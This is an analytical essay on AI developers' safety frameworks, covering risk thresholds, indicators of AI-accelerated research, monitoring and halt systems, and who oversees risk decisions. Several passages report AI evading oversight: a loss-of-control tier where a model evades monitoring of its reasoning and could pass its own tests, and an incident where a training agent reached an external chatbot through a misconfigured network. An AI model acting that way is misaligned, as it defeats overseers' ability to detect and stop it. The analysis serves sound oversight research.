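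| It has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make a strong safety argument | To delay until its own overall protection is at least as good |

The table leaves out the situation that prompted the rewrite, in which a competitor with weak safeguards is close behind. Anthropic says it would strongly consider a pause in cases these promises don't cover, but it doesn't commit to one. Anthropic also admits that it would often be unsure which situation it was in, and both promises require clear or strong evidence.

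Anthropic has since held back without such a promise. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reported on 30 November that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up. This is some evidence against the idea that a leading company can't slow down unless others do, but it doesn't refute the collective-action argument, which is mainly about stopping development. Amodei still says halting AI development is infeasible and undesirable, though he says Anthropic would stop if it concluded that nobody could build AI safely. That is a limit of a kind, but he doesn't say what level of risk would lead Anthropic to that conclusion.

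### When other companies' risks count

In its Risk Reports, Anthropic considers both marginal risk and what it calls absolute risk. To judge absolute risk, it asked in February how dangerous the world would be if every developer had similar models and practices. Under this test, a company with poor safeguards cannot excuse them by saying, even truthfully, that it added little risk to an already dangerous world.

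Anthropic's policy allows it to rely on marginal risk, meaning it can go ahead partly because its own contribution is small, even if it thinks the absolute risk across the industry is high. If it does so, it must explain how its models and safeguards compare with its competitors' and how the comparison affected its decision. It must also describe the benefits of going ahead and what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. Anthropic didn't need to rely on marginal risk in February because it rated all its priority risks low or very low.

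Ordinarily, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy, approve a Risk Report. If marginal risk plays "a major role" in the decision, the report also needs explicit approval from the board and from the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose the board and has no financial stake in Anthropic. This is a real check, because managers who want to release the model can't approve the report alone. Its weak point is that the Responsible Scaling Officer, who makes judgement calls about how to interpret the policy, could decide that the comparison with competitors played only a minor role.

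In a footnote to version 2.2 of the old policy, Anthropic had already said it might lower its required safeguards if another developer passed a capability threshold without equivalent protections, since Anthropic's own contribution to the risk would then be small. It promised that it would then acknowledge the overall danger and press the US government to act. The 2026 version moved this exception into the main argument of the policy and added approval by the board and the Trust.

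OpenAI has a similar clause in its April 2025 Preparedness Framework. If another developer releases a highly capable model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may adjust its own requirements, but only after rigorously confirming that this has happened. It must judge that the change won't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and announce the change publicly. It must also keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's and share information to support that claim. The clause doesn't require special approval. Under OpenAI's usual process, its Safety Advisory Group makes a recommendation and the company's leaders decide, though the board can reverse their decision.

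How much OpenAI's condition about keeping its safeguards stronger than the other developer's requires depends on that developer. OpenAI would have to stop more than 90% of dangerous requests if the other developer stops 90%, but only more than 20% if the other developer stops 20%. The condition that overall risk must not meaningfully increase should prevent the worst cases, as long as OpenAI applies it to the total effect of its changes and not to each small step.

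Stelling and colleagues share the Frontier Model Forum's worry about "risk creep", in which standards could fall across companies that measure themselves against each other. Suppose developers accept any release that raises the existing risk by no more than a tenth. If the risk starts at 1% a year and each release adds the full tenth, it passes 2% with the eighth release and is nearly 10% after 24. A fixed limit of 2% would have stopped the eighth release.

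A comparison with existing risks can use a baseline from outside the industry, as nuclear safety does. In 1986 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission set a goal that a nuclear plant should add no more than 0.1% to the risk of sudden death that its neighbours already face from all other accidents, such as car crashes and falls. Because this baseline doesn't depend on other nuclear plants, one badly run reactor doesn't loosen the limit for the rest. AI developers could measure their models against a similar baseline, such as the risk of a pandemic or a major cyberattack in a world without advanced AI. OpenAI does something similar for capabilities when it compares the help a model gives novices with the help they could get from the tools available in 2021.

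### Who should set the limit?

Campos and colleagues define risk tolerance as the total risk that society is willing to accept from AI, so they want regulators to set it through a democratically legitimate process. They argue that a developer that sets its own tolerance in the meantime should consult the public. If its limit is much looser than those used in other industries, they say it must justify the difference, for example with a detailed cost-benefit analysis.

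Anthropic says in its policy that the best arrangement is probably for third parties to decide which developers must present a safety argument and whether each argument is good enough. It suggests that auditors or standards bodies could do some of this work sooner, and it wants countries to use similar standards so that they don't compete by being lenient. Amodei has since outlined principles for legislation that begin with requirements to assess risk and also include outside testing and limits on how fast AI systems may improve themselves.

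However, requiring developers to assess risk is different from limiting it. Under Anthropic's proposal, an outside body would judge arguments case by case, while Campos and colleagues want that body to state the acceptable level of risk first. Anthropic wants flexibility because it can't yet specify which tests will show that a model has crossed a threshold, or which safeguards will be enough. That is a good reason not to fix the tests years ahead, but a weaker reason not to set an acceptable level of risk. A regulator could decide that a 1% annual chance of a given catastrophe is too high before anyone knows how to measure that chance, and then require developers to argue that theirs is lower.

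Numerical risk estimates could be falsely precise. Two honest teams could produce estimates a hundred times apart, and a company could choose the method that gave it a passing result. A regulator would need enough expertise to notice. But outsiders could dispute a calculation more easily than a company's claim that a risk is "acceptable".

Developers' influence over the law is another difficulty. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026) discusses a leaked draft bill from Anthropic that would have overridden a good deal of state law, and which he thought was not clearly better than passing nothing. He also writes that a company can be better than the alternatives and still not be good enough. A risk limit based on what the leading developers already do would have that weakness, because it would make the best current practice the standard even if the remaining risk was unacceptable.

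So far, governments have let companies decide what probability of catastrophe is acceptable. California's legislature has defined how severe an event must be to count as a catastrophe. It could also require each large developer to publish the highest annual probability of catastrophe it would accept, even before the state is ready to choose a figure itself.

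## Which risk indicators do developers track?

A company can track a risk without saying how much of it is acceptable. The invented bank, for example, could have tracked its peak load without choosing a 5% limit. AI developers mostly track their risks with capability thresholds and evaluations, which test how close a model is to a threshold. Together, these are the closest thing in their public documents to key risk indicators.

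A working indicator needs a number, such as 80% of capacity, and a schedule for measuring it. It also needs a trigger, meaning a rule for deciding when someone has to act, including what to do with a doubtful reading. Finally, it needs a required response, which for the bank was telling the risk committee within one working day. Developers usually publish a response and often describe a trigger, but they rarely publish a number. Their clearest published numbers are about how much AI is speeding up AI research, and outsiders have great difficulty checking those.

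### OpenAI's risk tiers

In its May 2026 legal framework, OpenAI sorts models into three tiers for each of three risks: cyberattacks, CBRN weapons and loss of control. In the first cyber tier, a model gives about as much help as public resources, or some technical help with known methods of attack. In the second, it removes a bottleneck for small groups, for example by automating a whole attack on a reasonably well-defended target. In the third, a model with the right tools can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or plan and carry out a new kind of attack given only a broad goal.

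OpenAI tracks these tiers with tests it runs before releasing a model, and it decides beforehand which scores would suggest that the model has reached the next tier. Its framework doesn't list the tests or the scores. OpenAI treats some tests as able to help rule out a tier, but none as proof that a model has reached it. To decide that, it also looks at evidence from human testers, outside experts and more expensive third-party evaluations, and then makes what it calls "a holistic judgment", so knowing the scores wouldn't be enough to predict the decision.

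This is because the bank's meter measures load itself, whereas a hacking test measures performance on practice problems, which may be easier or harder than real targets. The judgement can also lean towards caution. In August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that its Astra model had reached the critical level for cyberattacks, and that doubt was enough to bring in extra safeguards.

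OpenAI's older voluntary policy, the *Preparedness Framework*, sets out the required responses when a model reaches a threshold. If a model reaches the high threshold, OpenAI can't release it until it has sufficiently minimised the risks. If a model reaches the critical threshold, the policy also requires safeguards during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release the model.

In the second tier for loss of control, a model can reliably evade detection across a variety of evaluation methods, including monitoring of its written reasoning. A model that had reached that tier might therefore be able to pass the tests for it, so the indicator could read low because the risk is high.

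OpenAI tracks AI self-improvement under its *Preparedness Framework* and publishes a numerical threshold for it. It counts a model as critical if the model amounts to a superhuman research scientist, or if it brings about a generational improvement in one fifth of the time that similar progress took in 2024 and that pace lasts for several months. OpenAI's example of a generational improvement is the step from o1 to o3, and its example of the faster pace is four weeks.

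OpenAI calls the superhuman scientist a leading indicator and the one-fifth test a lagging one. The second label is accurate because, if "several months" means three, OpenAI would develop about three generations of models before the test confirmed that it had crossed the threshold. At the 2024 pace, the same progress would have taken well over a year.

### Google DeepMind's critical capability levels

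Google DeepMind calls its thresholds critical capability levels. In the September 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, which it has since updated, these levels covered CBRN weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and AI research. A model would reach one of the levels for AI research if it could fully automate the work of any Google team focused on improving AI, at roughly comparable cost. It would reach another if researchers had used it to speed up AI progress substantially beyond historical rates. Google DeepMind didn't say how large a speed-up would count as substantial.

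Google DeepMind's framework addressed the possibility that a model could improve between tests, which the other two companies left more to judgement. Its "early warning" evaluations had alert thresholds set low enough to flag a model that might reach a critical level before the next round of testing. The bank acts at 80% of capacity rather than 100% for the same reason. When a model set off an alert, Google DeepMind would draw up a response plan. But the framework didn't include the alert scores, so outsiders couldn't tell how early the warning would come.

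### Why twice as fast means 81 times

Anthropic has the most carefully defined numerical threshold, which is for automated AI research. It considers the threshold met if its models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, which it takes to mean within a factor of five. It also considers the threshold met if it observes or expects a doubling in the rate of AI progress and automated research is plausibly a substantial part of the reason.

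Doubling the rate means making as much progress in one year as the old pace would have brought in two. In Anthropic's example, a developer normally triples its training computing power each year and also triples what it gets out of each unit of that power. Its effective scale-up is then 3 × 3 = 9 times in one year, or 9 × 9 = 81 times in two. A developer that fits those two years into one has doubled its rate of progress, so the threshold in this example is 81 times, not 2 × 9 = 18.

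To check whether Anthropic had reached it, an observer would need:

- the computing power that went into each model, including unreleased ones, and the dates
- how much less computing power a new model needs to match an older one's results
- the old pace, which Anthropic defines as the fastest it kept up over at least three generations of models without much help from AI
- the other things that might explain a change of pace, such as hiring and spending on computers

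Anthropic keeps most of its risk indicators private. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the closest look an outside group has had. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR's staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, held about fifteen interviews, and reviewed internal data on test results, computing power, headcount and the use of AI. They measured progress with a version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many tests into one score.

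METR estimated that Anthropic's scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including every developer's models lowered the estimate to 1.4. METR also guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration.

These ranges are wider than they look. If a point on the index always stands for the same proportional gain in effective computing power, then a developer working at r times the old rate scales up by 9^r in a year:

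| Rate of progress, compared with the old rate | Effective scale-up in a year |
|---|---|
| 1 | 9 times |
| 1.4 (METR, all developers) | 22 times |
| 1.5 (bottom of METR's interval) | 27 times |
| 1.9 (METR's main estimate) | 65 times |
| 2 (Anthropic's threshold) | 81 times |
| 2.8 (top of METR's interval) | 470 times |
| 5 (OpenAI's threshold, if the old rate were the same) | 59,049 times |

OpenAI and Anthropic track the same risk, but OpenAI's lagging indicator would be met only at a speed far above the limit in Anthropic's policy.

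Anthropic's reading was even closer to the threshold. In August it told the public that AI was speeding up its research, but "not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that Anthropic was less certain in the private version of the same report. Its central estimate was just under two, and it thought the true figure was more likely to be lower than higher, but it considered it plausible that it had passed two overall. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied 1.97. A bank whose load had reached 79% could truthfully report that it was below 80%, but its risk committee would want the exact figure.

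In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in July was low. But it thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

This is the third grade of evidence, because an outsider inspected the indicator and reported on it. But Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR didn't have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster, so readers have METR's verdict but only some of the reasons for it.

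### Choosing the old rate

The result depends heavily on which period counts as normal. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, a blog post published since the Mythos Preview launch in April, reports two estimates that Anthropic made from its own scores. If the faster period begins with Claude Opus 4.5, growth rises from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year, or 1.86 times. If it begins one model later, with Opus 4.6, growth rises from 15.7 to 67.4 points a year, or more than four times. The first estimate is under the threshold and the second is more than double it. The second is much less trustworthy because it relies on very few models, but a company that wanted a particular result would have some room to choose the period that produced it.

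Using a baseline from further back can instead cause a false alarm. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best scores on its index began rising 90% faster in April 2024, around when developers turned to reasoning models. Compared with earlier years, the pace of progress had therefore nearly doubled before AI was doing much of the research. Anthropic's definition avoids this problem by comparing the current pace with the fastest pace sustained without much help from AI.

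Asking staff how much AI helps them is easier, but the answers are hard to use. In February Anthropic relied partly on a survey of its employees. METR thought the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk because the sample was small, because of how Anthropic had framed the questions, and because people are bad at judging how much faster AI makes them.

Even an accurate survey result would have to be converted into a rate of progress. Anthropic has estimated that staff would need roughly ten times the boost it had observed before overall progress doubled. A researcher at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, disagrees in *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*. He thinks progress would double if staff worked about five times as fast, and would far more than double if they worked 40 times as fast. If he is right and staff had become four times as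 productive, Anthropic would have been most of the way to its threshold, even though its own conversion put it a long way off.

If the reading reaches two, Anthropic would have to get an outside review of any heavily redacted Risk Report on such models, and its promises that depend on competitors would start to apply. The policy sets out stronger safeguards for this threshold only as recommendations for the whole industry, and it does not require Anthropic to stop when the threshold is reached.

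### Numbers, triggers and outside conditions

The table applies the four-part test to the thresholds described so far.

| Threshold | Number | When the company measures it | Trigger | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, cyberattacks | Test scores, not published | Before release, and sometimes during development | A judgement; being unable to rule out the next level can be enough | Safeguards before release, and during development at the critical level |
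| OpenAI, self-improvement | One fifth of the 2024 time | Over several months | The faster pace lasts | As above |
| Google DeepMind, AI research | None for "substantially" faster | At regular intervals | An alert from early warning tests | A response plan |
| Anthropic, AI research | Double the old rate | For Risk Reports, every three to six months | Anthropic observes or expects a doubling, plausibly due to automation | Outside review of heavily redacted reports; promises that depend on competitors |

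SaferAI found a similar pattern across the industry. Stelling and colleagues scored twelve companies' frameworks as of October 2025 and gave eight of them 10% or less for quantitative risk thresholds. No company scored above 10% for measurable targets for deployment safeguards, such as filters and user monitoring. That includes xAI, despite its one-in-20 rule for restricted queries, though they may have counted that rule as a risk threshold.

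Few of the companies committed to tracking conditions outside their own models, such as how skilled attackers are. Filling this gap would take fairly little effort, and it matters because risk can rise while a model stays the same. If twice as many criminal groups start using a model to write ransomware, the expected damage roughly doubles, but the model's capability scores don't change. Attackers can also build better software around an old model. OpenAI says it draws on outside research, market analyses and monitoring after release, which are the right sources, but it hasn't published a level of criminal activity that would make it act.

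A company could publish the test score that triggers action, keep the questions private, and explain any change to the score. Readers would then at least know when the company had changed its threshold. Publishing the exact questions could let the answers get into a developer's training data. One argument against publishing even the score is that tests can stop being useful, as Anthropic found when its most concrete research tests stopped registering improvements, and a score chosen two years in advance would probably turn out to be wrong.

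### The 35-second halt and other new figures

OpenAI has published several numbers about its safeguards since SaferAI's last round of scoring. This is an improvement, though few of the numbers are risk indicators.

| OpenAI's figure | What kind of number it is |
|---|---|
| A model's output stops within 35 seconds of a decision to halt it | A performance limit for one safeguard |
| Staff get an alert within 30 minutes after monitoring surfaces worrying activity | A target |
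| Staff should pause the activity if they can't clear the most serious kind of alert within 30 minutes | A trigger and a response |
| Monitoring takes computing power equal to about 20% of the use it watches | An estimate of cost |
| Astra refused 91.5% of prohibited requests in tests of attempts to get round its cyber safeguards | A test result |

In November 2026, OpenAI reported in its account of how it manages frontier risk that it can stop models within 35 seconds. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes the system it uses, which connects every research job that runs a model and can stop any of them centrally. According to *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), from the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞, the delay occurs because the system stores each job's permission to run for a short time before checking it again, and OpenAI is working to cut the delay to zero. The system also stops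 models if the Control Room itself fails.

Halt time is a good basis for a key control indicator because anyone with access could measure it in a drill. To use it this way, OpenAI would have to keep measuring it and decide what to do if a halt took, say, two minutes. OpenAI has published its limit on halt time but no record of drills, so outsiders can't tell how often the system meets it.

The 35-second figure also covers only the shutdown itself, which is the last step of a response. On 20 September, before OpenAI had described the system publicly, an agent in training sent a question to an external chatbot through a misconfigured part of the network. Monitoring caught this within 15 minutes, and a person began checking three minutes later, but the job stopped only after two and a half hours. It's unclear how much of that time staff spent deciding and how much the shutdown took.

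The two 30-minute figures, from OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), cover the earlier steps. The detection on 20 September was well within that standard. But if the alert was of the most serious kind, the job ran about two hours longer than OpenAI's rule from the previous month allowed. The time from the start of a breach to the halt would be a more useful indicator than any of these numbers, and OpenAI evidently has the logs to calculate it. OpenAI now also halts a job automatically when monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet, so the slowest part no longer depends on a human decision.

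OpenAI hasn't published a minimum refusal rate for this test, so readers can't tell whether Astra's 91.5% passed easily, only just passed, or didn't count towards the decision. National CIO Review's *OpenAI’s Astra Model Reaches ‘Critical’ Cybersecurity Level* reports that the earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol refused only 59% of such requests, so Astra's rate is a large improvement. But Astra failed to refuse about one request in 12. That would exceed xAI's limit of one in 20, though xAI's test may have been easier.

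Anthropic has gone further towards regular tracking. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* gives a snapshot of how much of the company's AI research is done by AI, how well the company oversees its AI agents, and how it divides up its computing power. Anthropic also plans to have evaluators from several outside organisations work inside the company and monitor measures like these. If it repeats the snapshot, readers will be able to follow the measures over time, which would be rare in this industry. The measures would become risk indicators once Anthropic set a level for each at which it had to act.

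### How often they measure

A threshold is only as useful as the last measurement. The companies' schedules differ in what sets them off:

| Company | Schedule |
|---|---|
| Anthropic, current policy | A Risk Report every three to six months, with extra analyses for significantly more capable or riskier models |
| Naver, framework of 2024 | Every three months, or sooner if performance has risen sixfold |
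| Microsoft, framework of February 2025 | Before, during and after key stages of development, then at least every six months |

Microsoft first screens its most advanced models for early signs of dangerous abilities, then assesses any model that shows them more deeply. It repeats the testing every six months because people find new ways to use and fine-tune a model after its release. Naver, a South Korean internet company, has promised to test quarterly, which is less of a burden for it than it would be for Anthropic because Naver is far behind the leading developers.

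Checks at fixed intervals become less effective as progress speeds up, because models grow more between them. If models scale up ninefold each year, they grow about threefold between two of Microsoft's six-monthly checks, and if they scale up 81-fold, they grow ninefold. With quarterly checks, growth between checks would rise from about 1.7-fold to threefold.

Naver's extra trigger is meant to deal with this, but a sixfold increase in performance is a high threshold. If performance means effective computing power, steady progress would have to run at more than three times the old rate to reach that threshold before the next quarterly test. The trigger would matter mainly if one new model was a very big jump from the last.

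Anthropic used to have a tighter rule of this kind. Under version 2.2 of its policy, it did a full assessment when a model had four times the effective computing power of the last one assessed, or when six months' worth of improvements from fine-tuning and similar methods had accumulated. A fourfold increase takes seven to eight months at the old pace and less than four at double that pace, so assessments would have become more frequent as progress sped up. Anthropic now does an extra analysis when it judges a model to be significantly more capable or riskier, but it hasn't set a numerical threshold. The new rule can catch dangers unrelated to computing power, but outsiders will find it harder to tell when an analysis is due.

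### Perplexity as a shared yardstick

On 22 November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed perplexity as an indicator that every leading developer could use. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text after pretraining, the first and usually largest stage of training. Eight days later, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman adopted it in a broader proposal to limit how far AI may exceed human abilities.

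Developers usually work with the logarithm of perplexity, which they call loss. A perplexity of 2 means that the model is, on average, as uncertain about the next fragment of text as if it had two equally likely options. A small change in loss can accompany a very large change in what a model can do. The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) reports that OpenAI's loss was about 0.99 at GPT-3.5, and that its models began to solve open problems in mathematics once it reached about 0.76. With natural logarithms, perplexity fell from e^0.99 ≈ 2.7 to e^0.76 ≈ 2.1.

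Under the proposal, developers would agree on a series of limits based on loss and other measurements. No developer would cross a limit until its ability to understand and monitor its models had reached a particular milestone. This pairs risk indicators with control indicators, as Campos and colleagues ask. Loss would also be a leading indicator, since a developer can measure it before training ends. But according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), OpenAI has left open both the first limit and what a developer would have to do to pass it.

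In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) calls perplexity a good candidate for one of several measures. He quotes a METR employee who prefers it to a cap on computing power, because much of the recent acceleration seems to come from using computing power more efficiently. In Anthropic's example, a cap on computing power would stop only one of the two threefold gains. A cap on loss would stop both, if they showed up in pretraining.

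Much of the progress now happens later. After pretraining, developers use reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results on tasks such as writing code. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, replied for Anthropic on 4 December. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, published Anthropic's own loss curve and welcomed the idea of shared measures, but he argued that loss has serious drawbacks as the basis for a limit. His main evidence, which oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) sets out, compares loss with Anthropic's version of the capabilities index:

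| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o1 have the same loss, but o1 is far more capable because of its later training. GPT-4.5 has the lowest loss of the four but scores below o1 and o3. A loss limit of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the strongest model in the table.

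Kaplan also thinks developers could shift the number by changing their mix of training data or the test format. His most serious objection is that a cap on pretraining would push developers towards more reinforcement learning, which he thinks may be more dangerous. This is a common problem with indicators. Peak load was a good warning sign for the bank partly because nobody was trying to increase outages while keeping load down.

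In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov estimates how much progress would continue under a cap. Among reasoning models that anyone can download, those with the same perplexity improved about 52% as fast as the best models overall, with a 95% interval of 35% to 75%. If this were also true of the leading companies' models, a cap would roughly halve the speed of progress at most. Ivanov is unsure that it would be, especially if later training became the only way left to improve. Halving the speed could still be very valuable if developers used the time to improve their monitoring, but they couldn't treat the cap as a ceiling on what their models can do.

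Kaplan would rather combine several measures, covering overall capability, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. That would close some of the gaps in the table, but it would also bring back the speedup measure, which METR could only estimate as between 1.5 and 2.8.

Either approach needs someone to compare the readings. OpenAI and Anthropic each measure loss on their own private code, so their numbers aren't on the same scale. Kaplan says only the slopes of the curves are comparable. According to The Rupture Brief, Altman and Brockman don't name an outside verifier in their essay. Kaplan suggests putting independent evaluators inside the companies, where they could at least check that a developer nearing a limit hadn't changed the test.

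## Who owns the risks, and who checks the owners?

An indicator is only useful if somebody has to act on it and somebody else checks that they do. AI developers publish a fair amount about who approves a model and who advises on it, but much less about who is accountable for each risk, and very little about internal audit.

### Running a risk, challenging it and auditing it

Large companies usually divide this work three ways, in a scheme that the Institute of Internal Auditors, the profession's main body, calls the three lines. Managers own the risks that their activities create. Risk and compliance staff advise the managers and challenge their ratings. Internal auditors check whether both groups do their jobs, and report to the board so that managers can't hide the findings.

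At the invented bank, the head of payment operations owns the risk of a long outage and runs the drills. A risk officer might ask whether the 92% pass rate comes from drills held early on Sunday mornings, when people make few payments. An internal auditor would check the drill logs for failures missing from the total. Each could catch a mistake that the other two had missed.

Safety frameworks don't fit this split neatly, mostly because the companies assign roles for each model rather than for each risk. Someone approves each launch, but the risk that a model helps someone build a weapon continues from one launch to the next, and readers usually can't tell who is responsible for it between launches.

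### Who does what at five developers

METR counts accountability among the common elements of safety frameworks, and most of the larger developers name at least one role or committee.

At Anthropic, the main role is the Responsible Scaling Officer. OpenAI has an internal Safety Advisory Group. Above that group is the Safety and Security Committee, made up of directors of the nonprofit that oversees the company.

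G42's framework of February 2025 assigns oversight to a Frontier AI Governance Board made up of the company's chief responsible AI officer, head of responsible AI, head of technology risk and general counsel. Despite its name, the board is a committee of managers, so SaferAI could credit it as a management risk committee. Microsoft's framework from the same month leaves the final decision on deploying a high-risk model to the executive officers responsible for AI governance. Because those officers can delegate the decision, it is hard to know how senior the person deciding will be.

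Under Amazon's 2025 framework, if a model passes a critical threshold, the team that tested it reports this to the chief security officer, legal counsel and the senior vice-president for the team that built the model. Senior leaders must then approve the safeguards before release. The vice-president has an interest in launching the model, so it helps that the result also goes to people who didn't build it.

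### Two reports on their way up

Anthropic and OpenAI publish enough detail for readers to trace a report from its first draft to the board. The table shows these steps for a Risk Report under Anthropic's current policy, and for the reports on capabilities and safeguards under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework.

| Step | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Drafts the report | Internal subject experts | Not named |
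| Reviews it first | Other staff, and usually trusted outsiders | Safety Advisory Group |
| Decides | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates |
| Hears about it | The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, promptly after approval; at least 200 employees get the full text | The Safety and Security Committee has "visibility into processes"; employees can ask for a summary |
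| Can reverse the decision | Nobody named | The board |

At both companies, the people who run the business accept the remaining risk. This is normal, as bank managers also decide how much risk to take within limits their board sets. But neither AI company has published such limits, so their chief executives have more freedom than bank managers do.

Anthropic sends its decision-makers the internal criticism along with the report, and the board and the Trust see that criticism too. This is a good rule because it stops managers from sending up a final draft with the objections removed. Anthropic doesn't say what happens if the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer disagree. It also gives the board no specific power to reverse an approved report, although a board can normally overrule a chief executive. The main exception is that the board and the Trust must themselves approve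 any report that relies heavily on comparisons with competitors.

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group has less power than its place in the process suggests. The company's leaders appoint its members for one-year terms and choose its chair. Short terms bring in new people, as OpenAI intends, but they also let leaders quietly drop a member who objects too often. OpenAI says its leaders can also decide without the group's participation, so the group can't "filibuster". Without this rule, the group could block a launch by never finishing its review, and would not have to defend a decision. But the rule also allows a launch to go ahead with no recommendation from the group.

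Board oversight at OpenAI is stronger than the company's April 2025 framework suggests. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, the attorneys general of California and Delaware obtained concessions from it. Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition that campaigns for OpenAI to keep to its charitable mission, says these allow the Safety and Security Committee itself to require safeguards and halt a release. The framework predates the deal and does not mention these powers or that the committee now belongs to the nonprofit's board.

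The committee has used its authority. Its chair, Zico Kolter, testified in the *Musk v. Altman* trial that it had twice formally asked for a model to be delayed, and that its requests for more data had held up other models. He said nobody at the company had pushed back. His testimony is the highest grade of evidence, but the reasons for the delays aren't public.

The committee's independence is less certain. Kolter was the only director of the nonprofit who did not also sit on the board of the for-profit company. The agreements require a second such director within a year, but OpenAI had not named one by September 2026. The committee's members are part-time, and Not For Private Gain found no public sign that the nonprofit had any staff dedicated to overseeing the company. Without such staff, the committee would depend on management to identify the risks that need its attention.

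### The officer who approves and oversees

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer does several jobs that a bank would keep apart. Under Anthropic's policy, the officer:

- approves decisions to develop or deploy models
- oversees how the company carries out the policy, including whether it has enough resources
- makes judgement calls about what the policy means
- receives and deals with reports that someone may have broken it
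- proposes changes to it

Suppose the officer approves a model after deciding that an ambiguous rule doesn't apply. An employee who thinks it does can report a possible breach, but the report may go to that same officer. If the officer's interpretation proves awkward, the officer can also propose rewording the rule, though the board has to approve the change.

Anthropic lets staff report possible breaches anonymously and choose who receives the report. The choices include an executive who doesn't work under the officer, and if the complaint is about the officer, at least one must be a board member. The board gets a quarterly update on all reports, whether or not Anthropic found them justified. In March 2026, Anthropic published an update to its reporting rules that gives employees a way to ask informally whether something might be a violation.

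These rules protect better against a dishonest officer than against an honest one who is too close to the decision. The policy doesn't bar the officer from holding another job. In October 2024 Anthropic gave the post to Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer. If he still holds it, one of the company's most senior scientists also approves what its scientists build. The European code's model arrangement avoids this by giving risk management to an executive who does not also run research or products.

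OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group has a milder version of the same conflict, because it assesses each model and also oversees, with the head of the safety organisation, whether the company follows the framework. It doesn't make the final decision, so it is mostly checking other people's choices. But leaders can ignore it more easily than they can ignore Anthropic's officer, who has real power over a launch and is somewhat less independent as a result.

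### OpenAI's owners, by subject

The clearest public evidence of risk owners at OpenAI comes from conflicting accounts of a reorganisation. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) relays a Financial Times report that OpenAI had disbanded the team that assessed catastrophic risks and had given responsibility for areas such as biology and cybersecurity to senior staff in existing teams. OpenAI denied disbanding the team and said it had research leaders for cybersecurity, for biological and chemical risks, and for AI self-improvement, all reporting to Saachi Jain, its head of safety.

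Both accounts describe separate people in charge of separate risks, so that division seems safe to accept. It would fill the owner column of a register, at least by role, for all three categories that OpenAI tracks under its Preparedness Framework. But it is still only a company's statement, and it doesn't specify what each leader is answerable for. A research leader might own the risk itself, with the power to demand stronger filters, or only the tests that measure it.

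Constantin worries that no single team now has the whole picture. Splitting the work by subject makes it clearer whom to ask about biology, but somebody has to notice when two risks interact, for example when a model that is good at hacking could be used to steal one that is good at biology. A central risk function does this in a bank, and Jain may do it at OpenAI.

Whom the head of safety reports to also matters. In July, *OpenAI's head of safety is reportedly leaving as part of company reorganization* (Chen, 2026) reported that an executive in charge of both research and safety would take over the role. It is unclear from the August statement whether Jain reports to such an executive. If so, researchers and the people who challenge their work have the same boss, who would have to settle their disagreements while also being responsible for research results.

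OpenAI's legal framework of May 2026 assigns responsibility to companies instead of people. OpenAI OpCo LLC is responsible for complying with California's law, and OpenAI Ireland Limited with the European code. The Irish company's directors oversee systemic risk for European purposes. A regulator can use the framework to work out which company to fine, but engineers can't use it to find out whom to contact when a filter fails.

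The framework is more specific about its own upkeep. Seven roles or groups can propose changes, including the Safety Advisory Group, the chief compliance officer and the general counsel. The legal department runs the process, and material changes go to the Safety and Security Committee and the Irish board. At least once a year, OpenAI assesses whether the framework is still adequate. If OpenAI finds that it has broken the European part, it has to write and carry out a plan to fix the problem. This is useful compliance work, but it isn't an independent audit, because the legal department both manages the updates and helps decide what the assessment considers.

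Not For Private Gain calls the legal framework a watered-down version of the older one. One of its complaints is that the Safety Advisory Group is no longer responsible for deciding whether a model has crossed a threshold or whether its safeguards are sufficient. That overstates the change a little, because the legal framework refers readers to the older one for details of how OpenAI governs deployment. But it is unclear whether California could fine OpenAI for breaking a rule that appears only in the older framework.

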